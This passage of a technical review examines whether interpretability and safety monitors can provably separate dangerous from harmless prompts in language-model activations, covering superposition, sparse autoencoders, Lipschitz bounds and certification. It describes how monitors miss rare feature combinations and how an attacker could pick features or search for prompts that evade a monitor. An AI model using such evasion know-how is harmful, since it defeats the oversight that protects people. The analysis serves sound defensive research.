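Researchers use trained dictionaries of 65,536 features. For that many features in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the bound gives a coherence of at least 0.015, so the guarantee covers at most 33 features at once. There are about 10¹²² ways to choose 33 features, and the guarantee would separate these combinations, but only by a small margin. If features are either on or off, the guaranteed margin is about 0.13 for combinations of up to 33 features and 0.73 for up to 16.

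These figures are optimistic because no set of directions reaches the bound here. Reaching it would require all pairs of directions to overlap equally and the directions to cover the space evenly. By a known theorem that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, 1/μ would then have to be an odd integer, except when N is n + 1 or 2n, but here it would be 66.1. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.1, for which the guarantee covers only five features.

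Combinations of features can remain distinct even beyond the point where coherence guarantees it. Random directions satisfy the independence condition for up to 2,048 features, and restricted isometry can hold well past the point where coherence stops giving a guarantee. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when there are many more features than dimensions, coherence can never certify more than about √n of them at once, which is a limit of the proof method.

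### Every combination, or most of them?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also study a simple decoder that a network could apply in a single step. It takes the inner product of the state with a feature's direction and classifies the feature as present if the result is above a threshold. When features are either on or off, the inner product is 1 plus interference from the other features if the feature is present, and only the interference if it is absent.

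One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every inner product equal to 1/7 or −1/7. When three features are present, the reading is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 5/7 for a present one, so a threshold in between works for every combination. When four are present, the reading can be 4/7 for both absent and present features. Their theorem confirms that the decoder misreads some combination of at most four features under any choice of thresholds. They also show a combination of six that it decodes perfectly, because interference happens to raise the reading of every feature present.

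The worst-case limit for such evenly spread directions is the same as the coherence condition, (2k − 1)μ < 1, so it grows like √n. A better limit can be proved for typical combinations, in which each feature is present independently with the same small probability. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel, and with high probability the decoder reads every feature correctly as long as the average number present is well below n/log N. With 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features, √n is 64 and n/log N is about 370.

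At this size, however, the constants in their theorem for typical combinations cancel its advantage. For 99% reliability and directions at the Welch bound, it covers an average of about 21 features, fewer than the 33 covered by the worst-case guarantee. The theorem covers more than the worst-case guarantee in larger layers. With four times as many dimensions and features, it would cover an average of about 95, compared with 66.

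Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a related result for random directions. Fix any one combination of k features, then draw the directions at random. If there is no other noise, the inner-product decoder reads every feature to within an error ε, except with probability δ, provided that

n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

Setting ε to 1/2, so that a threshold of 1/2 separates present from absent features, gives these figures for 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions:

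| Directions | Features present, every combination | Features present, 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| At the Welch bound | 33 | about 21 on average |
| Random | 5 | 31 |

The 99% in the bottom row is the chance that the decoder reads a given combination correctly when the directions are drawn at random. A trained network has only one set of directions, and some combinations will fail every time. There are about 10¹¹⁵ ways to choose 31 features, so a 1% failure rate allows more than 10¹¹³ combinations that the decoder always misreads.

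### Why dangerous combinations need the worst case

A decoder can be accurate on average yet fail on the combinations of features that matter. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which two features share one dimension and the state is the strength of the first minus the strength of the second. A decoder reports the first feature if the state is positive and the second if it is negative. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the decoder explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. But both features are present in one input in 10,000, and then the state is zero and the decoder reports neither.

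A dangerous request can also combine familiar features in an unusual way. Many harmless prompts mention a pathogen and many others ask for step-by-step instructions, but a monitor has to detect when a prompt does both. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little downside, while features that often occur together may need more separation. If a harmful combination rarely appears in the training data, training therefore does little to make the network keep it distinct.

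An attacker can also choose the combination. With 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 30 features picked at random typically change the reading of an absent feature by about 0.09. But if the attacker picks the 30 features whose directions overlap most with that feature's, its reading rises to about 1.7, above the 1 that a present feature normally gives. Nine well-chosen features are enough to pass a threshold of 1/2. Vompa's theorem doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that the choice of features doesn't depend on the directions. The attacker would still have to find a text with exactly these features, and there may not be one, but an auditor who relies on typical-case guarantees is assuming that nobody will find one.

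Another complication for a monitor of combinations is that its errors tend to come in groups. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a layer that stores features along random directions and has a separate output for every pair of features. Each output should be 1 only if both features are present. The layer computes it by taking the dot product of its state with the sum of the two features' directions and comparing the result with a threshold. The dot product is about 2 if both features are present, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

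They calculate how wide the layer must be for the expected number of wrong outputs to shrink to zero, and how wide it must be for all outputs to be correct with a probability approaching one. When N is vastly larger than k and the threshold is 1.5, the first requirement needs a width of about 16k log N, while the second needs only 8k log N. With the best threshold, these widths fall to 4k log N and 2k log N.

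Ruling out every error takes less width than limiting the average number of errors because many outputs share each feature, so one unlucky reading can cause errors in many pairs. If one input in 10,000 produces 1,000 errors and the others produce none, the average is 0.1 errors per input, although 99.99% of inputs have no errors. An auditor should therefore check how errors are distributed over inputs as well as their average number. Both requirements still apply only to typical cases, since Li and colleagues draw the directions and the features present at random.

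### What does a linear decoder cost?

Probes and the inner-product decoder are both essentially linear, since they read a feature from a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a state. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. A layer represents features linearly if its states are sums of feature directions. The features are linearly accessible if, for each feature, a fixed weighted sum of the state's numbers gives its value to within some error ε. States of the form Wx represent features linearly by definition, but those features may not be linearly accessible.

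If a linear decoder has to work for every k-sparse combination, with strengths between −1 and 1, the required width grows almost as fast as k². A width n of order (k/ε)² log N is enough, because random directions can then have pairwise inner products below ε/k in magnitude, so that k features together cause an error of at most ε.

Proving that no linear decoder does much better is harder, because a probe need not point in the same direction as its feature. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. A probe for "cat" can still avoid all interference if it is perpendicular to the "happy" direction. To cover every choice of probes, they consider the table of inner products between all probes and all feature directions. Each diagonal entry must be close to 1, because each probe has to respond to its own feature. With only n dimensions, the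 other entries cannot all be tiny. This is true for every large subset of the features, so many pairs must interfere, and some probe must respond to at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are present together.

This gives a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(N/k). Garg and colleagues show that the bound also holds when the decoder adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to the weighted sum. Such a function can still improve decoding on average. In Shi and colleagues' example with two features in one dimension, the best linear decoder explains half of the variance, while the nonlinear one explains 99%.

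A decoder that searches for the best explanation of each state needs much less width. *Compressed sensing*, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, provides several such decoders. *Basis pursuit* looks for the list x with the smallest total strength that reproduces the state. *Matching pursuit* finds the direction that best matches the state, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. For suitable W, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse list exactly when the width is of order k log(N/k).

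Up to constants, these are the widths known to be enough:

| Decoder | Every combination | A given combination, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | k² log N | k log N |
| Basis pursuit | k log(N/k) | k log(N/k) |

Linear decoders therefore need the most dimensions in the worst case, which is also the case that matters for rare dangerous combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million features, 100 of which are present. By their figures, nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

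Both numbers are rough because they come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. The 20,000 is also an extrapolation, because Garg and colleagues' lower bound holds only if the allowed error ε is larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√N. In this example that threshold is 2.2, which is larger than any feature's strength. With an allowed error of 0.5 and a million features, the bound applies only when at most 36 features are active at once. The scaling is well established, but it does not yet show that linear probes must fail at the size of current models.

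### Do trained networks fit the model?

In very small networks, researchers can find the codes in the weights. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies networks, mostly with one hidden layer, trained to evaluate logical formulas such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)". It proposes that these networks use *feature channel coding*, in which each pair of inputs joined by "and" has its own small set of neurons. In a hand-built example, x₃ and x₆ both connect to neurons 4 and 10 with weight 1. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of its inputs and sets negative results to zero, so it is active only if both inputs are on. Neurons 4 and 10 together are the code for "x₃ and x₆". Codes can share neurons, and they interfere little as long as the overlap is small.

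Adler and colleagues found such codes in the trained networks using only whether each weight was positive, negative or zero. The patterns occurred much more often than chance would predict and emerged gradually during training. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit codes with little overlap, and their accuracy fell. Training did not seem to produce another method. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can produce codes with a limited capacity, although logical formulas are a much simpler task than language.

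Other small networks learn regular arrangements of directions. Shi and colleagues describe 2022 experiments in which networks had to store more features than they had dimensions. Some arranged the feature directions as opposite pairs, triangles like the one in the colour example, pentagons or tetrahedra. The arrangement depends on the training objective and the data, and correlated features can form clusters or rings instead. Researchers have also found that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, so a single direction per feature cannot describe them.

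For large models, researchers have to estimate W. They usually train a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) asked whether these dictionaries reflect something real in the network. They assumed that states have the form Wx, with x sparse and W satisfying the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and derived that as a dictionary grows, it should keep the most common features and add rarer ones.

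The tests used two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of data shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparse features, the overlap was usually zero and never above 15%. These results support the idea of a stable set of features, but about 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries did not persist, and the tests did not measure restricted isometry itself.

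Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether a guarantee applied to trained dictionaries. In this design, each dictionary direction uses only a few of the layer's dimensions, so it can be proved that different sparse combinations have different states if two measurable quantities are small enough. The main tests used a small language model, Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and up to 128 of them present. In every trained dictionary tested, the measured values were too large for the proof to apply. A guarantee based on coherence would not have applied either, because the Welch bound limits it to at most 12 features at once in a dictionary of this size, and the main experiments used 64.

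The learned dictionaries also leave a large part of each state unexplained. With a standard dictionary and 64 features, the autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the state by about 34% of the state's length. Matching pursuit on the same dictionary reduced this to 27%. If the 64 features had equal strength and nearly perpendicular directions, the state would be about eight times as long as one feature's contribution, and the unexplained part would be more than twice as long as that contribution. Adding or removing one feature moves the state by exactly one contribution, so the half-distance rule guarantees correct decoding only if the error is at most half a contribution. Real features have unequal strengths, and the unexplained part need not point in a harmful direction, so decoding can still work, but the half-distance rule cannot guarantee it.

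### Why sparse autoencoders misread new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested decoders on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. For example, it might contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders that worked well on the training combinations failed on the new ones.

This can happen to a probe in the three-colour example. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect red using only two states, red with green and green with blue. The straight line that best separates them passes exactly through the state for red with blue, so the probe cannot classify that new pair. A decoder that uses all three directions and rules out negative strengths can detect the red in it.

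A sparse autoencoder computes its list of features in one pass, using an encoder fitted to the training data. Vompa argues that this makes it an essentially linear decoder, which could explain the failures, and tests autoencoders that refine their answer in several steps. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the real states with a standard autoencoder's reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was only 0.041 with an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, but 0.132 with another iterative method after 16 steps, so more computation at reading time doesn't always help.

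The results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues point to a different cause: errors in the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. In artificial data where they knew the true directions, a decoder that searched separately for each state recovered the features of new combinations almost perfectly. The same decoder failed when they gave it the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned, many of which were substantially wrong. An older method of learning dictionaries found better directions when there were few features, but it also failed as their number grew.

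This is compatible with the improvements from matching pursuit, because a decoder can reproduce a state more closely without identifying the right features. Searching separately for each state also improved some results on real language models, whose true directions are unknown. With a learned dictionary, this search beat standard sparse autoencoders at detecting known properties on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B.

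For an auditor, wrong directions are a more serious problem than a weak decoder, because coherence, restricted isometry and the margins that follow from them are all properties of W. If the learned W differs substantially from the directions the network uses, a guarantee calculated from W may hold for the dictionary but not for the network.

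## Can a network's minimum distance be proved rather than sampled?

To rule out close activations for untested pairs of inputs, an auditor needs a proof about the network itself, not just about a sample of prompts or a learned dictionary. Such proofs exist for some types of layer, for networks built entirely from those layers, and for very small networks. These methods fail for the last-token states of a standard language model, and results from complexity theory make an efficient general method unlikely.

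### What a sample shows

The smallest distance in a sample is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because the sample may not include the closest pair. Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest final-layer distance of 0.620 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the minimum over all prompts is at most 0.620 and could be zero.

A sample can, however, put an upper bound on how common close pairs are. Suppose a fraction p of the pairs from some distribution are closer than a chosen distance. The probability that N independent pairs include no such pair is (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/N, so an auditor who finds no close pair can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N, or below 0.1% if N is 3,000.

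The rule applies only to independent pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 5 billion pairs, but they built them all from the same 100,000 prompts, which form only 50,000 pairs with no prompt in common. The rule therefore gives a rate below 0.00006, a bound about 100,000 times weaker than 5 billion independent pairs would give. It also covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution as the sample. An attacker who wants a dangerous prompt that looks harmless to a monitor will search for one rather than draw it at random from a source like Wikipedia.

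When inputs vary continuously, as images do, a network can give every sampled input a different code and still map the regions around two of them onto overlapping codes. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on 20 points from a V-shaped curve. The standard versions mapped distant parts of the curve to overlapping codes, even with 256 units per hidden layer.

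The paper's remedy is a training penalty on pairs of inputs whose codes are too close together. Despite the paper's title, this does not certify that the trained network is injective, because the penalty is an average over sampled pairs and injectivity depends on all of them.

### Lower bounds for single layers

A proof usually starts with the lower Lipschitz constant of each layer, which is the smallest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. For a linear layer, this is the smallest singular value of its weight matrix, which is quick to compute. An orthogonal layer, which only rotates or reflects its input, has a constant of exactly 1.

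Many networks follow a linear layer with a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This can destroy information, because a single neuron that computes max(0, x) outputs zero for every negative x. Adding a second neuron that computes max(0, −x) makes x recoverable, since x equals the first output minus the second.

In 2022, Puthawala and colleagues proved the general condition for a ReLU layer to be injective, which is that the weight vectors of the active neurons must span the whole input space for every possible input. If the biases are zero, an input and its negative typically activate sets of neurons with none in common. Each set has to span the space, so an injective layer needs at least twice as many neurons as input dimensions.

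*Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) bounds a ReLU layer's lower Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. The constant lies between σ/2 and σ, where σ is the smallest singular value among the weight matrices of all sets of neurons that can be active together.

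In the example with two neurons, A is 1, so the constant must be between 0.5 and 1. The inputs 1 and −1 are 2 apart, and their outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart. The ratio of output distance to input distance is about 0.71, the smallest for any pair of inputs.

The best earlier lower bound was √(A/2m) for a layer with m neurons. With 16,384 neurons, that is about 0.0055√A, around 90 times weaker than the new bound. But calculating A can still require checking an enormous number of active sets.

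*Residual blocks* are much easier to handle. They add an update to their input, so the output is x + H(x). If H has an upper Lipschitz constant c, it moves two inputs by amounts that differ by at most c times the distance between them. By the triangle inequality,

‖x + H(x) − x′ − H(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖H(x) − H(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖.

If c is below 1, the block therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of the distance between any two inputs. With the update H(x) = −cx, the block keeps exactly that fraction, so the bound cannot be improved in general. At c = 1, the block with this update sends every input to zero.

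### What happens over many layers

The lower Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so two layers that each keep at least half of every distance together keep at least a quarter. After 32 such layers, the guaranteed fraction is 0.5³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two inputs at distance 1 could then have states closer together than the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic.

A transformer layer normally contains two residual blocks, one for attention and one for a feed-forward network, so a 32-layer model has 64. For the product to guarantee half of the original distance, c could be at most about 0.011 in each block. A change in a block's input could then change its update by only about 1% as much, so the block could do little useful computation.

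The product of the layers' lower Lipschitz constants can greatly underestimate the network's true constant, because different layers may shrink different directions. Suppose one layer halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a lower Lipschitz constant of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But the two layers cancel out, so every distance stays the same. A tiny product therefore makes the proof too weak to be useful, but the states may still be well separated.

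### Why attention breaks the argument

The residual bound requires an update with a Lipschitz constant below 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The attention weights depend on products between tokens. If three tokens have the values −s, 0 and s, all the products for the middle token are zero, so it gives equal weight to all three. If its value increases slightly, the weights shift towards s and away from −s. With the attention parameter set to 1, its output changes at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3. This is about 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100, so no constant bounds the rate for every s.

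Real transformers normalise the inputs to attention, which bounds them and so makes the Lipschitz constant finite. Kim and colleagues warn that it can still be very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves an upper bound of 1 for a version of attention whose inputs all have length 1. A bound of 1 would be just too large, because 1 − c would be zero, so a designer would also have to scale down the output.

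Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention mechanism to compute weights from the distances between tokens, and divided its output by a proven upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. On predicting text one character at a time, their eight-layer model had a test loss of 1.079, compared with 1.017 for the standard model. With 16 layers, their model's loss fell to 1.029, while standard models deeper than 10 layers failed to train at the same fixed learning rate.

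The upper bound grows with the length of the text, so dividing by it shrinks attention's contribution more for longer texts. The experiment used small models, and the loss in performance could be larger in a modern language model.

Even this design guarantees no margin for the last token's state. The residual argument applies to the states at all positions together, and two prompts can differ clearly at an early position while their last states are almost the same. There is also a topological obstacle. A 1,000-token prompt enters a model of width 4,096 as 4,096,000 numbers, and any continuous map from that many dimensions to 4,096 must give some different inputs the same output. The last state therefore has no positive lower Lipschitz constant over all possible input vectors. A proof for the last state would have to use the fact that real prompts contain only vectors from the vocabulary.

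Restricting the inputs to real tokens still doesn't give a margin that holds at every length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, consider two prompts of n tokens that differ in one token before the last. In a transformer with L layers, they prove that the final outputs differ by at most

C(ln n)^(L−1)/n,

where C depends only on the network. The division by n reflects the dilution that Barbero and colleagues described. Each layer after the first adds a factor of ln n, because the changed token also influences the positions in between.

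This is more general than Barbero and colleagues' result about repeating the last token, but it is of little use for prompts of realistic length. With 32 layers, the formula's value starts to fall only at about e³¹ (3 × 10¹³) tokens. Qiao and colleagues also leave out the normalisation layers that real models use.

### Networks with a lower bound built in

Coding engineers usually design a code so that its minimum distance is easy to prove, rather than trying to prove it for an arbitrary code. Network designers can do the same. Most such work limits how much outputs can change for a given change in input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks with built-in upper bounds on this change, which can certify a prediction in a single run of the network. Fewer designs also guarantee a lower bound on the change.

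*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) introduced a network called BiLipNet. The designer can choose a lower bound μ and an upper bound ν on the factor by which the network scales distances, and the formulas for the weights keep the network within these bounds throughout training. Each nonlinear layer has the form μx + H(x), where H(x) − H(y) never points against x − y for any two inputs x and y, so the term μx guarantees the lower bound even if H is large. A BiLipNet layer could have a μ of 0.1 and a ν of 10, whereas a residual block with c below 1 can never double a distance.

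Placing orthogonal layers between these layers makes the network more flexible without changing the bounds. In a test on a step function, with limits of 0.1 and 10, BiLipNet came much closer to the best possible fit than networks that controlled c by rescaling their weight matrices. It needs about 1.5 times as many parameters as those networks.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes another way to set both constants, starting from networks whose output is a convex function of the input. *LOInK* (2026) uses BiLipNet to find joint positions that bring a robot to a desired pose. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses it to plan robot movements within a safe region, where the ratio ν/μ limits how far the planned paths can stray from straight lines. The latter paper describes BiLipNet's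 bounds as the tightest known to its authors.

These guarantees apply only to networks built this way, so they can't certify an existing language model. A BiLipNet also has as many outputs as inputs, whereas a language model has to summarise a long prompt in one state of fixed size.

### Exact answers for small networks

For small networks, a computer can sometimes check every input without running the network on each one. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for *binarized* networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. A neuron is active when at least a certain number of its inputs match its weights. The tool turns this condition into a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that stores repeated parts only once. It then combines the diagrams of all neurons and layers.

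Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits. The time needed to cover all possible inputs rose steeply:

| Input pixels | Hidden neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 0.8 seconds |
| 16 | 96 | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 25 | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | stopped after 8 hours |

The tool can handle larger networks if it only considers images close to a given one. In tests on eight networks with ten images each, it succeeded in all 80 cases when up to four pixels could change. It succeeded in 75 cases with up to five pixels and 48 with up to six, and ran out of time or memory in the rest. For one network with 784 input pixels and 180 hidden neurons, the six-pixel cases took four minutes on average, although there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ images within that distance.

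The tool uses these diagrams to compute a *safe Hamming distance*, the number of pixels that can change, whichever pixels they are, without changing the predicted digit. For the network with 784 pixels, the safe distance was 6 for eight of the ten images and 0 for one. The network already misclassified the remaining image. For a network with 100 pixels and 100 hidden neurons, the safe distances ranged from 0 to 4 for the six images it classified correctly. Computing one of these distances took more than two hours.

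A safe distance of 6 means that any image the network classifies differently is at least seven pixels away. This is a minimum distance between inputs, and it doesn't show that the internal activations stay apart. But the diagrams also record which hidden activations each input produces, so a similar search could in principle look for two inputs with the same hidden state.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their tool's exact counts of the nearby images a network misclassifies with estimates from NPAQ. Those estimates should be within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count at least 80% of the time. They were that close in 89 of the 115 cases NPAQ could solve, or 77%.

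### Why there is probably no efficient general method

Finding a minimum distance is already hard for linear codes. Even with the weight rule, a brute-force search through a binary code with 100 message bits has to check about 10³⁰ codewords. Alexander Vardy proved in 1997 that computing the minimum distance of a binary linear code is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that solved every case would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

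For features, the analogous quantity is the spark of the matrix W, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved in 2014 that computing the spark is also NP-hard, as cited in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024). A brute-force check that all combinations of up to 33 features from a dictionary of 65,536 have different states would have to test about 10²²⁵ sets of 66 columns.

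Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each neuron takes at most two inputs. The proof turns a directed graph into a layer with one neuron per arrow, each comparing two inputs. The order of the input values determines which neurons are active, and these neurons span the input space exactly when their arrows connect the whole graph. An efficient test for injectivity would therefore also solve a graph problem that they show to be NP-hard.

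Deciding whether a layer is injective is a problem in coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" has a short proof. One input whose active neurons fail to span the space proves that a layer isn't injective. No comparably short proof is known for every layer that is injective, and most researchers doubt that one always exists. Similarly, an auditor can disprove a claimed margin with a single pair of prompts, but many successful tests don't prove it.

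The best algorithm of Froese and colleagues runs in time that grows like (d + 1)ᵈ for d inputs. With ten inputs, that is about 26 billion steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the layer. An older method takes about 2ᵐ steps for m neurons, or about 10⁴⁹³² steps for a layer with 16,384 neurons. Deep networks are harder still to analyse layer by layer. If every layer is injective, so is the network, but a network can be injective even when some of its layers are not, because a later layer only has to separate the outputs that earlier layers produce.

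These results concern exact answers in the worst case. They do not rule out guarantees for networks with special structure, such as BiLipNet, or bounds that are valid but loose. The same distinction applies to upper Lipschitz constants. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that computing them exactly is intractable even for some of the simplest convex networks. But if the activation functions never increase distances, multiplying together the largest singular value of each weight matrix gives a valid upper bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes this bound as quick to compute but typically loose. For a residual block, it is useful only if it is below 1.

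### Certificates for listed inputs and small regions

A computer can easily establish the margin of a finite list by calculating every state and comparing them. For 10,000 requests that a model should refuse and 10,000 that it should answer, this takes 20,000 runs of the model and 100 million comparisons. The result is exact for those requests, apart from small numerical differences between computers, which the auditor can subtract from the margin.

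A list can also include every small change of a certain kind. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt has about 128 million variants that differ in one token. Computing all their states would take a lot of processing but would be possible. About 8 × 10¹⁵ variants differ in two tokens, too many to check one by one.

To cover a continuous region around each input, the auditor needs an upper bound on how much the network can stretch distances there. Suppose two inputs have states 4 apart, and the network stretches distances by at most a factor of 10 within 0.1 of each input. Moving either input by up to 0.1 then moves its state by at most 1, so the states of any two inputs, one from each region, are at least 2 apart.

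Finding a good stretching factor is the difficult part. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, exact methods for such regions work only on small networks, while a popular method that samples gradients gives tighter estimates but no certificate. For a language model, the regions would also consist almost entirely of vectors that correspond to no token, so a certificate would cover numerical changes to the input vectors but not a reworded request.

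Certificates for separate regions don't automatically combine into one for the whole input space. For example, a network could map each number to a point that moves steadily around a circle as the number increases. Within any short interval, different numbers map to different points, and the distances between the points are close to the distances between the numbers. But numbers a full turn apart map to the same point. To rule out such collisions, an auditor has to compare every region with every other, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of regions.

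## Can a representation ignore harmless changes and still separate dangerous ones?

A network with a proven lower bound on distances, such as BiLipNet, keeps all different inputs apart, even two requests that differ only in a spelling mistake. Error-correcting codes are designed to do this. In the seven-bit Hamming code, messages that differ in a single bit have codewords at least three bits apart. But a network that has to handle new inputs should give similar inputs similar states, so that what it learned from one carries over to the other. A safety monitor needs a state that barely changes when a user corrects a typing error but changes a lot when a user replaces "5 mg" with "50 mg".

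### How far can one word move a state?

An upper Lipschitz constant L limits how much a network stretches distances. If two inputs are at distance t, then

‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ ≤ Lt.

Suppose the distance t between two prompts is the number of words someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Then "Can a baby take 5 mg?" and "Can a baby take 50 mg?" are at distance 1, and so are "You can mix these cleaners" and "You cannot mix these cleaners". If L is 3, the states in each pair are at most 3 apart, so the half-distance rule covers only disturbances below 1.5 at best. To cover all disturbances below 4, the states would have to be at least 8 apart, which requires an L of at least 8. But an L of 8 also allows a harmless change, such as replacing "baby" with "infant", to move the state by as much as 8.

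Suppose an auditor wants to prove, from L alone, that harmless changes of up to u words never make a prompt look like its dangerous counterpart t words away. Those changes can move the state by up to Lu, which must be less than half the margin m. Since m is at most Lt, the proof requires Lu < Lt/2, or u < t/2. L cancels out, so stretching all distances by a larger factor doesn't help. If one word separates a safe prompt from a dangerous one, then t = 1 and u must be below one half, so the proof doesn't cover even one harmless word change.

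A network can do better than this proof suggests, because L measures only how much the network stretches the changes it stretches most. A layer could multiply changes in dose by 8 and changes in style by 0.1. But the network has to learn in training which changes matter, and the number of changed words is a poor guide. "Would five milligrams be all right for an infant?" means the same as the first question but shares no words with it.

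This problem affects software agents that compare texts by the distance between their embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compares faithful restatements of a decision with reversals, such as adding a "not". The word overlap with the original was about 72% for reversals and 6% for restatements. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement appeared to move the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did. When a controlled design separated the effect of word overlap from the effect of meaning, the reversal moved it farther in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the embeddings do respond to negation, but a fixed distance threshold could still accept a reversed decision and reject a faithful restatement.

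### Codes that preserve similarity

Animal brains may face the same conflict. Many neurons respond only to stimuli within a certain range, such as lines at certain angles or locations in one area of a room. This range is called the neuron's receptive field. Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, simulated groups of 75 such neurons. Each stimulus has a 75-bit codeword that records which neurons are active.

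They compared these codes with two kinds of random code that had the same length, the same number of codewords and a similar share of active neurons. They made one kind by shuffling the bits of each codeword separately, and the other by drawing codewords at random with a fixed number of active neurons. They then sent 10,000 codewords from each code through a simulated channel that flipped some bits, and a decoder picked the most likely original codeword.

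The decoder did much worse on the receptive-field codes. In every condition, it recovered fewer than 80% of their codewords exactly, while its results for the random codes were close to perfect at low noise. A small change in the stimulus often crosses the edge of just one receptive field and switches one neuron, so the nearest other codeword is typically one bit away. These codes use far more neurons than they need to label the stimuli, but the extra neurons don't increase the distance between neighbouring codewords.

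In the receptive-field codes, unlike the random ones, Hamming distance correlated with the distance between stimuli, so decoding errors tended to produce a stimulus similar to the true one. When Curto and colleagues also counted answers close to the true stimulus as correct, the receptive-field codes quickly caught up with the random ones. For angles, they caught up completely at a tolerance of about 5%, roughly consistent with the errors of 4 to 12 degrees that people make when judging orientation. Curto and colleagues suggest that a code may correct errors weakly because it reflects relationships between stimuli, though they don't prove that it has to.

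What the neighbouring values represent determines whether this tolerance is acceptable. It rarely matters if a decoder mistakes a line at 30 degrees for one at 32, but near the maximum safe dose of a drug, an equally small difference can change whether the dose is safe.

Codes for whole numbers make the trade-off easy to calculate. In ordinary 8-bit binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so these neighbours differ in every bit. Davies, Aitsam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Hamming Cliff*, studied three alternatives in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. A Gray code changes one bit at each step. A thermometer code switches on one more bit at each step, so the Hamming distance between two codewords equals the difference between the numbers. In a Johnson code, the Hamming distance equals the shortest distance between the numbers around a circle, which suits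 quantities such as the time of day.

The table compares these codes for the numbers 0 to 255. It also includes the simplex code, an error-correcting code in which every pair of codewords is the same distance apart.

| Code | Bits | Minimum distance | From 127 to 128 | From 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Gray | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermometer | 255 | 1 | 1 | 255 |
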